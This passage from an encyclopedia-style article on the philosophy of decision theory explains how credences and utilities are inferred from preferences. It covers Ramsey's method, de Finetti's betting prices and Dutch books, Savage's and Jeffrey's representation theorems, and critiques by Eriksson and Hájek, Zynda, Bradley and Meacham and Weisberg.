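which simplifies to (2x − 1)[U(Lisbon) − U(home)] = 0. Since she prefers Lisbon, the second factor is not 0, so x must be 1/2. We don't need to know how much she prefers Lisbon. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out, Ramsey's definition of credence presupposes that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

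Finding a suitable p takes some care. When Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel measured utilities in the 1950s, they used a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, so that neither result would mean anything to their subjects.

Next, we use p to build a utility scale. We give Lisbon a utility of 10 and home a utility of 0, which only fixes the zero and the unit. If the woman is indifferent between a weekend in York for certain and "Lisbon if p, home if not", York has a utility of 5. An outcome she finds as good as "Lisbon if p, York if not" has a utility of 7.5. With enough outcomes to choose from, we can keep halving the intervals to measure the utility of any outcome as precisely as we like. Suppose a week at the seaside has a utility of 6.

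Now we can read off her credence in any other proposition. Let r be the proposition that it will rain in Madrid tomorrow, which doesn't matter to her in itself. She is indifferent between the seaside for certain and "Lisbon if r, home if not". So

6 = 10 × P(r) + 0 × P(not-r),

and her credence in r is 0.6. In general, the credence is the gap between the sure outcome and the worse prize, divided by the gap between the two prizes. Had we given home a utility of 4 and Lisbon 34, the seaside would have come out at 22, and the credence would still be 18/30 = 0.6. If she did care about rain in Madrid, the description of each prize would have to include the weather that came with it.

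Ramsey extended the method to conditional credences. Suppose she has some credence above 0 that a storm will reach Spain tonight. She compares two arrangements that both leave her at home if there is no storm. If there is a storm, one sends her to York, while the other sends her to Lisbon if it rains tomorrow and leaves her at home if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between them, her credence in rain given a storm is 5/10, or 0.5. She has this preference now, before she knows whether a storm is coming, so we can't infer from it what she will believe tomorrow if one arrives.

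None of this commits anyone to formalism. In 1926 Ramsey thought he was measuring a psychological state. Three years later, in a short postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he instead treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

### Betting prices

In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti equated a person's probability for A with the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if A is true and nothing otherwise. If that price is 0.60, her probability for A is 0.60.

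Betting prices that break the probability axioms expose an agent to a sure loss. Suppose she will pay 0.60 for a 1-unit bet on A and 0.60 for a 1-unit bet on not-A. A bookmaker sells her both and collects 1.20. Exactly one of the bets wins, so he pays back 1, and she loses 0.20 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If she would instead sell each bet for 0.40, he would buy both. She would collect 0.80 and pay out 1, again losing 0.20.

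The bookmaker can use a similar trick if her prices violate the addition rule. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and her prices are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for "A or B". The bookmaker sells her the bet on "A or B" and buys the other two from her, so she pays 0.6 and receives 0.5. Any winnings from her bet go back to him, because "A or B" is true exactly when one of the other bets wins. She therefore loses 0.1 for certain.

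If her prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss. Each bet has an expected gain of zero by her own probabilities, so any finite set of them does too. If every possible result were a loss, the expected gain would be negative.

The argument does not depend on a real bookmaker. Bets on A and on not-A together amount to 1 unit for certain, described differently, but she values them at 1.20, so her preferences conflict. The conflict arises only if she has both prices at once. If she pays 0.60 for a bet on A on Monday, changes her mind, and pays 0.60 for a bet on not-A on Tuesday, she also loses 0.20, but whether that reveals any fault depends on diachronic norms, which concern how attitudes should change over time.

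Money makes a poor unit for these prices. Buchak describes Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 proposal that the utility of a person's total wealth is its logarithm, so that each extra pound matters less the richer she is. Suppose someone has £100, this utility function, and a credence of 0.5 in A. She will pay at most £38.20 for a bet that pays £100 if A is true, and will demand at least £61.80 to sell the same bet. She has no single price, and neither figure is the £50 that would match her credence. Small stakes reduce the distortion, since she will pay up to 49.9 pence for a bet that pays £1. Stating the prices in units of utility removes it, but we first need something like Ramsey's method to find the utilities.

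### Savage's theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences between lotteries can determine a utility function if they satisfy certain axioms. A representation theorem like this one shows that some pair of probability and utility functions represents an agent's preferences as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the lotteries' probabilities as given, but the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

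In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The state of the world is the condition of the sixth egg, and the outcome is what happens to the cook. Savage defines an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
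| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage's main conditions on preferences between acts are these:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive: if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states. Suppose two plans both end in a five-egg omelette if the egg is rotten. Replacing that omelette with toast in both plans should not change which plan she prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
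- She ranks outcomes the same way in every state. Carrying an umbrella is better in rain than in sunshine, so "carrying an umbrella" is not a full enough description of an outcome.
- The event she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. If she would rather win £10 on the egg being good than on rain tomorrow, she would also rather win £1,000 on the egg.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.
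- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many cells so improbable that changing either act's outcome in any one cell would not reverse her preference. A long enough series of coin tosses provides such cells, since each exact sequence of results is very unlikely.

The proof uses these conditions to derive first her probabilities and then her utilities. Her preferences between bets show which propositions she thinks more probable. If she would rather have a prize depend on A than on B, she is more confident of A. The last condition then lets us divide the states into many cells that she considers almost equally probable. If a bet on A is as good to her as a bet on 600 of 1,000 such cells, her credence in A is about 0.6, and finer divisions make the figure exact. Once we have her probabilities, we can treat acts as lotteries, and her preferences between them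 determine her utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed.

If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, then by his theorem there are a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when it has a higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, provided that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

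For a formalist, the theorem changes what it means to tell someone to maximise expected utility. Buchak points out that a person who thinks utility is real can treat this as advice about fitting preferences to beliefs and desires. A formalist can only be asking for preferences that satisfy the axioms. If the cook's preferences are circular, she has no utility function that she is failing to maximise. A formalist also cannot explain why she broke the egg by saying that breaking it had higher expected utility, since the higher number only represents her preference for breaking it.

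### Whether an agent has credences about her own acts

Savage's cook has credences about the egg but none about whether she will break it, because acts are not propositions in Savage's framework. Jeffrey treats acts as propositions, so in his framework she can also have a credence that she will break the egg. Buchak explains that Jeffrey saw preferences as between items of news, so the cook may prefer the news that she breaks the egg to the news that she doesn't.

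Savage also requires preferences between far more acts than anyone could perform. His framework counts every function from states to outcomes as an act, including one that produces a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and wastes the other five if it is good. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that an agent should not have to rank acts that she thinks impossible, such as controlling whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. Jeffrey's framework can leave such acts out. It contains the propositions that the agent considers possible and their combinations using "and", "or" and "not".

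Without these artificial gambles, we need another way to infer beliefs from preferences. One of the axioms that the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied for Jeffrey's theory provides a test. In the picnic example, suppose someone likes Alder and Buckeye Parks equally and Cedar Park less. If she likes "Alder or Cedar" as much as "Buckeye or Cedar", she considers Alder and Buckeye equally probable. Now suppose Alder and Buckeye each have a utility of 10, and Cedar has a utility of 0 and a probability of 0.2. If Alder has a probability of 0.3, "Alder or Cedar" has a utility of 3/0.5 = 6. If Buckeye has a probability of 0.2, "Buckeye or Cedar" has a utility of 2/0.4 = 5. She then prefers "Alder or Cedar", which shows that she considers Alder more probable than Buckeye.

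The frameworks can also lead to different choices. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, an agent can take a closed box or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that one, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Suppose utility equals dollars and she is 99 per cent confident that he has predicted correctly, whatever she does. Jeffrey's formula weights each outcome by its probability given the act, so taking one box scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000. On Savage's approach, the contents of the closed box are a state that she can't affect, with the same probability under either act, so taking both boxes scores 1,000 more. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes, however, that Jeffrey's framework can also work with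 a causal rule, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, instead of his formula.

Some philosophers think Savage was right to leave out credences about one's own acts. Buchak cites Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who argue that a person can't assign probabilities to acts under her own control. The betting definition works poorly for such credences. Once the cook has bought a bet that pays 1 unit if she breaks the egg, she can break it and collect. The price she would pay for the bet therefore depends on how much she minds breaking an egg, not on how confident she was that she would do it.

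Savage's and Jeffrey's frameworks both include preferences that choices could not reveal. Savage's agent has preferences about impossible acts, and Jeffrey's has preferences about things nobody can choose, such as tomorrow's weather. A formalist who wants every preference to be testable must therefore work with fewer preferences than either theorem uses.

### People whose bets do not match their beliefs

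In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue against the betting definition with cases in which people's betting behavior doesn't match their beliefs. The owner of a football team may bet on it out of loyalty, paying much more than his confidence that it will win would justify. A puritan who thinks gambling is a sin refuses all bets, yet she surely has opinions about the weather.

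Including loyalty among the team owner's desires can explain his bet. Suppose his credence in victory is 0.5, and backing his own team is worth 0.4 units to him regardless of the result. He will pay up to 0.9 units for a bet that returns 1 unit if his team wins. A man with a credence of 0.9 and no loyalty will pay the same. The price alone can't distinguish them, so the definition needs the information about desires that it was meant to avoid. Ramsey's requirement of ethical neutrality addresses part of this problem by excluding bets on outcomes the agent cares about in themselves, such as the team's victory, but it doesn't remove the value the owner attaches to placing the bet.

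The standard reply to the puritan case is that credences depend on dispositions to bet, so it doesn't matter if she never bets, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Eriksson and Hájek answer that dispositions can mislead in the same way as actual bets, since the owner is disposed to overpay and the puritan is disposed to refuse. We could ask what she would pay if she had no objection to gambling, but a woman without her religious convictions might also have different beliefs about many other things. Stipulating that her credences stay the same would make the definition circular.

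Being offered a bet can also change what a person believes. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* develops this objection against both Ramsey and de Finetti. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent confident that nobody will offer her a bet today. If someone offered to sell her a bet on that proposition, she would pay nothing for it, because the offer would make the proposition false. Her price would match her credence after the offer, not her present credence of 0.95.

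These cases count more against de Finetti's definition than against the broader idea that credences summarise preferences. The puritan carries an umbrella when the sky is dark and leaves early when she expects traffic, so many of her preferences depend on her beliefs without involving a wager. Ramsey remarked that going to the station is a kind of bet that a train will run. But to work out from such everyday choices that her credence is 0.6 rather than 0.7, we also need her preferences among finely graded gambles, which she may not have.

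### Revealed preference in economics

Economists have their own version of the view, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s and starts with what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. To be consistent, she must never buy the other basket when she could afford the first.

Suppose that in one week apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four oranges. She could have bought four apples and two oranges for £8. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends £10 on four apples and two oranges, though her earlier basket would now cost £8. Each week she turned down the cheaper basket, which she chose in the other week. No single utility function for which more fruit is always better can represent both choices. We can tell this from the prices and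 her purchases, without asking how much she enjoys oranges.

Modern defenders say that economics needs nothing more. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), argue that economic models make claims about choices, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. A study showing that shoppers feel no pleasure when they choose the basket with the highest "utility" would not contradict the model's predictions. Ken Binmore, in *Rational Decisions* (2009), holds that we assign an option a higher utility because someone chose it, and warns against saying that she chose it because it had a higher utility.

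The approach suits much of what economists do. In her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma describes how economists have used expected utility theory to explain the shape of demand curves, the market for insurance, and why sellers of high-quality goods may leave a market in which buyers can't judge quality. An insurer setting premiums needs to know how many people will buy at each price. It can treat two customers who would always make the same choices alike, even if one worries constantly and the other buys out of habit.

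However, a purchase reveals a preference only given what the buyer thought she was choosing. Someone who buys toadstools believing they are mushrooms has not revealed a preference for poison. Savage's framework can describe the purchase as an act that leads to a good dinner in some states and to hospital in others. But to know which act she chose, we need to know what she thought would happen in each state, and we cannot determine that just by watching her pay.

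### Preferences at one time and choices over time

If a probability function and a utility function summarise someone's preferences at noon, she must have all those preferences at noon, but she can't make all the corresponding choices then. Even ten states and ten outcomes give 10 billion of Savage's acts, and considering one a second would take more than 300 years. Most of the preferences must therefore be dispositions. A person can be disposed at noon to choose tea over coffee and coffee over water, even if nobody offers her any of them.

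Elliott distinguishes two senses of "measurement". One is assigning numbers to represent a quantity, which is the subject of the representation theorems. The other is finding out empirically what the numbers are, for example by watching someone bet. The assignment can concern a single instant, but finding out the numbers takes time, so anyone who combines a choice made at nine o'clock with one made at ten has to assume that the relevant preferences didn't change in between.

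Ramsey's method can give the wrong credence if it combines utilities and preferences from different times. At nine o'clock, an experimenter finds that the woman in our example assigns a utility of 10 to Lisbon, 6 to the seaside and 0 to home. Then the sun comes out, and her utility for the seaside rises to 7 while the others stay the same. At ten, he offers her the seaside for certain or "Lisbon if it rains in Madrid, home if not". Her credence in rain in Madrid has been 0.7 all morning, so she is indifferent, because 10 × 0.7 = 7. But the experimenter still uses 6 as the utility of the seaside, so he records her credence as 0.6.

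He could guard against this error by asking his first questions again at the end. If the seaside now comes out at 7, he knows something has changed, though not exactly when. If it comes out at 6 again, she may have kept the same preferences, or she may have remembered her earlier answers and wanted to seem consistent. He could instead ask her to fill in a long list of choices and carry out one at random. That shortens the gap between her decisions, but she still works through the list one line at a time.

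Even when someone reverses a choice, it can be hard to tell whether her beliefs or her desires changed. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one when they planned a week ahead. When the experimenters gave them a surprise chance to revise their plans a week later, only 20 per cent chose the healthy snack. Their desires may have changed. But someone who always prefers fruit when she isn't hungry and chocolate when she is might make the same switch because she has learned how hungry she is.

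The same difficulty affects tests of the axioms. Suppose someone chooses b over a on Monday, c over b on Tuesday and a over c on Wednesday. If she had all three preferences at once, they formed a cycle and violated transitivity. If she changed her mind on Wednesday, she may have satisfied every axiom on every day. Thoma discusses another way to remove the cycle, by describing the outcomes more finely. If "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes, her choices no longer form a cycle. But if we may always do this, no pattern of choices can conflict with transitivity. John Broome's solution is to add a principle that it is irrational to prefer one outcome to another when they differ only trivially. That principle restricts what people may care about, beyond requiring their preferences to be consistent.

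The psychologist Ward Edwards accepted in 1954 that experimenters have to assume constant tastes. Without that assumption, he wrote, "no experiments on choice can ever be meaningful". This qualifies the claim that preferences can be tested but states of mind can't. An experiment with several choices tests the axioms together with the assumption that preferences stayed fixed. If the results conflict with that combination, the choices alone don't show which part to reject.

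A formalist can treat constant preferences as a modelling assumption and keep it as long as the predictions succeed. This works well for an insurer with thousands of customers, whose individual changes of mind may cancel out. It is less helpful with the shopper and her oranges. To decide whether she was inconsistent or her tastes had changed, we would want to know whether she had grown tired of oranges or had read something about apples that made her want more of them.

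## Beliefs and desires as states of mind behind preferences

Realists about belief and desire think that different states of mind can lead to the same choice. One shopper stops buying oranges because she is tired of them, and another because she has read that they damage her teeth. For a realist, a credence of 0.6 in rain is a feature of a person's mind at a particular time and one of the causes of her preferences. A realist, unlike a formalist, can therefore say that a woman took her umbrella because she was fairly confident of rain and hated getting wet. Her confidence also makes a shower less surprising to her and affects what she says when a friend asks about the weather.

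### What the states of mind are

In his later work, Jeffrey held that preferences measure credences much as a thermometer measures heat. A hot bath makes the mercury rise, but the heat is not the height of the mercury, and the reading can be wrong. In direct sunlight, for example, a thermometer gives too high a reading for the air temperature. Similarly, a loyal football owner's bet indicates more confidence in his team than he has. If credences were simply betting prices, as de Finetti proposed, this kind of error would be impossible.

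Physicists can explain heat as the motion of molecules, so they can explain why a thermometer works and when it won't. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goes on in a mind with a credence of 0.6. Jeffrey's comparison shows how preferences could be evidence of credences, but not what credences are.

Eriksson and Hájek, who made the case against the betting definition, think we shouldn't look for another definition to replace it. They treat credence as a primitive concept, which we use without defining it, as we use "point" in geometry. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has opinions about what will happen but no preferences about it. He may be more confident of rain than of snow, but if every outcome has a utility of 5 for him, every option has an expected utility of 5 whatever his credences. His preferences therefore fit every probability function. Savage's theorem excludes him because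 he is indifferent between all acts.

Taking credence as primitive leaves open what makes someone's credence 0.6 rather than 0.63. Elliott compares the problem with weight. We can represent weights with numbers because the relations between weights have the same structure as certain relations between numbers. Someone who takes credence as primitive still has to say which relations between beliefs let us represent credences with numbers in the same way.

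Lewis tried to explain credences and desires by their place in a whole person. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and which events depended on which. We must work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires, subject to several constraints. The beliefs and desires must make his behaviour rational, so if he raises his arm, doing so then must be a good idea according to those beliefs and desires. They must also be roughly what we would believe and desire in his place, given a shared way of learning from experience and shared basic values.

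Suppose Karl takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey. He may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may believe that umbrellas cause rain and want to get wet. Either explanation makes his behaviour rational, but we should prefer the first, because anyone with Karl's experience of umbrellas would reject the belief that they cause rain. On Lewis's account, Karl's attitudes are whichever ones make best sense of him, and the evidence for them includes much more than his preferences. His past experience, for example, helps settle what he believes and desires at a given moment.

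In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) concedes that he had stated the problem too individualistically. Karl, the person being interpreted, is a member of a kind, so facts about the other members also matter. A state that makes Karl whistle could still be a fear of dogs if it makes most people keep away from dogs.

### Zynda's alternative to probabilities

Even if a person has particular credences and desires, her preferences at one moment may not single them out. Savage's theorem gives one probability function and a utility function with only the zero and unit left to choose, but this uniqueness holds only among representations that use probabilities and rank acts by expected utility. Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences are consistent with degrees of belief that don't obey the laws of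 probability.

In Zynda's example, we replace each probability P(A) with the number b(A) = 9P(A) + 1. A contradiction gets 1 and a tautology gets 10. These numbers break the addition rule. If rain has a probability of 0.2, then b(rain) is 2.8 and b(no rain) is 8.2. They add up to 11, but b(rain or no rain) is 10.

We also have to change the rule of choice. Instead of weighting each utility by P, we weight it by b − 1. Take the woman with the umbrella and her utilities on Monday, which were 8 and 6 for carrying it in dry and wet weather, and 10 and 0 for leaving it. With a credence of 0.2 in rain, the two rules give these scores:

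| | Expected utility | Score with b − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 | 7.2 × 8 + 1.8 × 6 = 68.4 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 7.2 × 10 + 1.8 × 0 = 72 |

The new scores are always nine times the old ones, so the two rules always rank the options the same way. The old rule would not work with the new numbers, because weighting the utilities by b itself gives 82.4 for taking the umbrella and 82 for leaving it, which is the wrong order.

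Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give an example that is harder than 9P + 1 to dismiss as a mere change of scale, like that from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They replace any probability P below 1 with 1/(1 − P) − 2. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 become 0 and 0.5, while 0.8 and 0.9 become 3 and 8, so the second of two equal steps becomes ten times as big as the first. A suitable rule of choice will still fit the same preferences, since the agent could turn each number x back into the probability 1 − 1/(x + 2) and then maximise expected utility.

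### Money that is worth less in the rain

Even if we insist on representing an agent's preferences with probabilities and expected utility, Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state.

Imagine a woman who doesn't mind whether she gets a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow or one that pays £10 if it stays dry. If her utilities are equal to pounds in all weathers, her credence in rain must be 0.5. But she might be 80 per cent confident of rain and find money worth a quarter as much on a wet day, because she wants to spend it at the beach. A ticket that pays £x in the rain and £y in the dry has an expected utility of

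- 0.5x + 0.5y on the first description,
- 0.8 × x/4 + 0.2y = 0.2x + 0.2y on the second.

The second figure is always two fifths of the first, so both descriptions fit her preferences among all such tickets. In general, we can multiply a state's probability by any positive number if we divide every utility in that state by the same number and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Here we multiplied the probability of rain by 4. With a large enough number, we could have brought her credence in rain as close to 1 as we liked.

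Changing the prize from money to, say, chocolate doesn't help, because perhaps everything is worth a quarter as much to her in the rain. That would be a strange way to feel, but no preference between Savage's acts rules it out. We also can't describe the prize as "£10 on a wet day", since Savage's framework would then include an impossible act that produces £10 on a wet day if the weather is dry.

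Meacham and Weisberg attribute the problem to Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, who published on it in 1990. They add that anyone who uses Savage's theorem to show how a rational person must be has to say that such a person values a given outcome the same in every state. It is hard to see why rationality should require that.

### One ranking from credences of 0.5 and 0.75

Jeffrey's framework can handle "£10 on a wet day" as a proposition that is false on dry days. But it leaves a different choice open, even with his convention that a tautology has utility 0.

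Suppose a woman is wondering whether her sister will visit on Sunday. Her credence in a visit might be 0.5, with a utility of 1 for a visit and −1 for no visit. Or her credence might be 0.75, with utilities of 2/3 and −2, in which case she expects her sister and would be badly disappointed if her sister didn't come. Both pairs of credences and utilities obey Jeffrey's rule, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 and 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.

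Both pairs give the same ranking, which isn't surprising with only these propositions. The result also holds when we divide the possibilities further, for example by whether her sister, if she comes, stays for dinner or leaves early.

| Proposition | Credence, first pair | Utility, first pair | Credence, second pair | Utility, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and stays for dinner | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
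| Visits | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Visits and leaves early | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Stays for dinner or doesn't visit | 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.70 | −0.14 |
| Doesn't visit | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The utilities in both columns fall from top to bottom. To get the second pair, we used a general transformation. Choose a positive number a and any number c for which 1 + cU(X) is positive for every proposition X that has a probability above 0. Then define

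P*(X) = P(X) × [1 + cU(X)] and U*(X) = aU(X) / [1 + cU(X)].

In the example, a = 1 and c = 0.5. (Without Jeffrey's zero, the transformation is P* = P(cU + d) and U* = (aU + b)/(cU + d), where ad − bc is positive, cU + d is positive throughout, and cU + d equals 1 for a tautology.)

We can check this using Jeffrey's rule, which implies that P(X)U(X), like P(X), adds up over incompatible propositions. P* is P plus c times PU, so it adds up too. Because a tautology has utility 0, P* gives it probability 1, so P* is a probability function. The product P*U* is a times PU, so it also adds up, and the new pair therefore obeys Jeffrey's rule. As long as 1 + cU stays positive, U/(1 + cU) increases whenever U does, so the ranking is the same.

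Bolker's test for equal probability, which we used for Alder and Buckeye Parks, still works because it compares propositions that the agent likes equally, and the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. But we can't use it to determine whether a welcome proposition is more probable for her than an unwelcome one. The woman finds a visit as likely as no visit on one description and three times as likely on the other.

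In *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory*, Bradley (1997) takes this result as a formal statement of a familiar problem about other minds, that people's observed behaviour doesn't settle what they believe and desire.

### Ways to settle the numbers

If there is no limit to how good or bad things can be for the agent, the transformation does not change her credences. In that case c must be 0, because a positive c would make 1 + cU negative for a proposition with low enough utility, and a negative c would make it negative for one with high enough utility. Only the unit of utility is then left to choose.

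Wide limits on utility have nearly the same effect. If other things in the woman's life had utilities from −100 to 100, c would have to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and her credence in a visit between 0.495 and 0.505. If her utilities ranged only from −1 to 1.6, her credence could be anything from about 0.19 to 1.

This reply uses only preferences as evidence, but it assumes a lot about them. Few people have any idea whether their desires have a limit, and it would be odd if the answer determined how confident they are of a visit. Unlimited utilities also create a problem because they allow gambles with infinite expected utility. For example, a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on gains 1 unit of expected utility from each possible outcome, without end.

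James Joyce, a philosopher who has developed Jeffrey's theory, proposes that we consult the agent's beliefs directly, using her judgements about which of two propositions is more probable alongside her preferences. In our example, one such judgement can be enough. If she thinks a visit exactly as likely as no visit, her credence is 0.5 and the second pair is wrong. Any two propositions that she considers equally probable but doesn't like equally serve the same purpose, as long as their probability isn't 0. The transformation would multiply their probabilities by different factors unless c were 0.

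The same kind of evidence helps with the tickets. If a woman thinks rain is more likely than not, her credence in rain is not 0.5, whatever her preferences between tickets. By comparing rain with events on a fine enough scale, such as the possible results of a long series of coin tosses, she could tell us whether her credence is nearer 0.7 or 0.8. Realists can use these judgements as evidence because they think her credences cause her judgements of probability just as they cause her bets. Formalists will object that the theory deals only in choices, but realists have no reason to accept that restriction.

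Bradley instead extends the range of preferences to include conditionals such as "if my sister visits, she'll stay for dinner". This conditional sounds like good news, so it can't be the same as the proposition "she stays for dinner or doesn't visit", which is slightly bad news in the table because it makes a visit less likely.

One natural way to value the conditional is to suppose that a visit would include dinner, without changing the probability of a visit. The conditional then has a utility of 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.3 on the first pair, and 0.75 × 0.89 + 0.25 × (−2), or about 0.17, on the second. Suppose the news that the library will be open on Sunday also has a utility of 0.3 on the first pair. The transformation turns this into 0.3/1.15, or about 0.26, on the second. A woman described by the first pair is indifferent between the two pieces of news, but one described by the second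 prefers the news about the library, so we can tell from her preference which pair is wrong.

Bradley proves that a suitable preference ranking of conditionals determines a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for its scale. The proof relies on Ernest Adams's thesis that the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A. Other philosophers have proved that no ordinary proposition could always have that probability, so Bradley treats a conditional as expressing different propositions in different contexts. His method needs no evidence beyond preferences, but someone who rejects this account of conditionals has no reason to trust the probabilities and utilities it produces.

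We may not need to settle on one set of numbers. A bath can be at 40 degrees Celsius and 104 degrees Fahrenheit without having two temperatures. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines whether rival representations of an agent describe different minds or are different notations for the same one. Zynda, as Meacham and Weisberg describe his position, holds that any two representations of the same preferences are different notations for the same mind. On this view, the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those that all the representations share. It can then be a fact that she thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is much more likely.

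Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much. We couldn't say that one person is more confident of rain than another, though that may be why only the first says it will rain. We also couldn't explain why a person can immediately choose between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and on George W. Bush being an alien, but would have to think if the choice were between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. Scientific reasoning also depends on how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. On a standard account, seeing a white shoe supports "all ravens are black", but only by a tiny amount.

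The comparison with temperature is convincing for 9P + 1, which keeps the order of her credences and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. It is much less convincing for the two visits or the two tickets. A woman who confidently expects a visit will be more surprised if nobody comes than one who thinks a visit is as likely as not, and she may already have cooked for her guest.

### Whether representation theorems can found decision theory

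Meacham and Weisberg argue that even if only one pair of functions fits an agent's preferences, that pair might not describe her mind. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he prefers the course that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same functions as before the blow, but they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

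A critic could reply that such a mind is impossible, because credences and desires can't be so completely disconnected from preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra assumption about psychology that the theorem doesn't establish. They argue that no version of the assumption works, because as a claim about real minds it is either contradicted by the evidence or unsupported by it, and as a definition it makes the result about something other than the beliefs and desires we started with.

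The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known test of whether real people satisfy the sure-thing principle, one of the conditions of Savage's theorem. We can set out the test as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| Gamble 3 | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
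| Gamble 4 | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3. Gambles 1 and 2 differ only on the first eleven tickets, where they match gambles 3 and 4 respectively. If someone maximises expected utility, preferring gamble 1 means that 0.11U(£1 million) is greater than 0.10U(£5 million) + 0.01U(nothing). Preferring gamble 4 means that it is smaller, so no utility function allows both preferences. Meacham and Weisberg report Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 finding that people consistently make such choices, and cite experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suggesting that people often violate transitivity.

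Everyday behaviour raises the same doubt. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Meacham and Weisberg object to explaining this by saying that these people enjoy saving a fifth of the bill more than saving $10. If we count every impulse and habit as part of a person's utilities, they argue, utility becomes whatever is left of preference once we have taken out belief. It would then be trivial that people maximise expected utility, and we could no longer say that someone gave in to temptation against her own better judgement.

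A more cautious claim is that people come close to satisfying the conditions, so the functions describe them approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories describe behaviour more closely, including cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's later account of how people choose under risk. They acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility as a description of behaviour. But settling for an approximation also means losing the exact account of credence that made the theorems attractive, and we knew without a theorem that people tend to risk more on things they are more sure of.

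Someone could also make the weaker claim that the functions *would* describe us if our preferences met the conditions. Meacham and Weisberg point out that people could come to meet the conditions in many ways, for example by having credences that obey the axioms but choosing by a rule other than maximizing expected utility. We have never observed such people, so we have no evidence about which way they would meet the conditions.

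The remaining option is to define "credence" and "utility" as whatever functions the theorem assigns. On that definition, most people have neither, because their preferences violate the theorem's conditions. The few who do have them automatically maximise expected utility, so advising them to do so would make no sense.

The argument also applies to attempts to prove that people *ought* to maximise expected utility. If rational preferences satisfy Savage's conditions, then by his theorem a rational person will choose as if she were maximising expected utility. But Meacham and Weisberg describe a man called Jones, who prefers to pour an aged malt whisky down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. If his preferences as a whole match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, he satisfies all of Savage's conditions while acting against his own desires.

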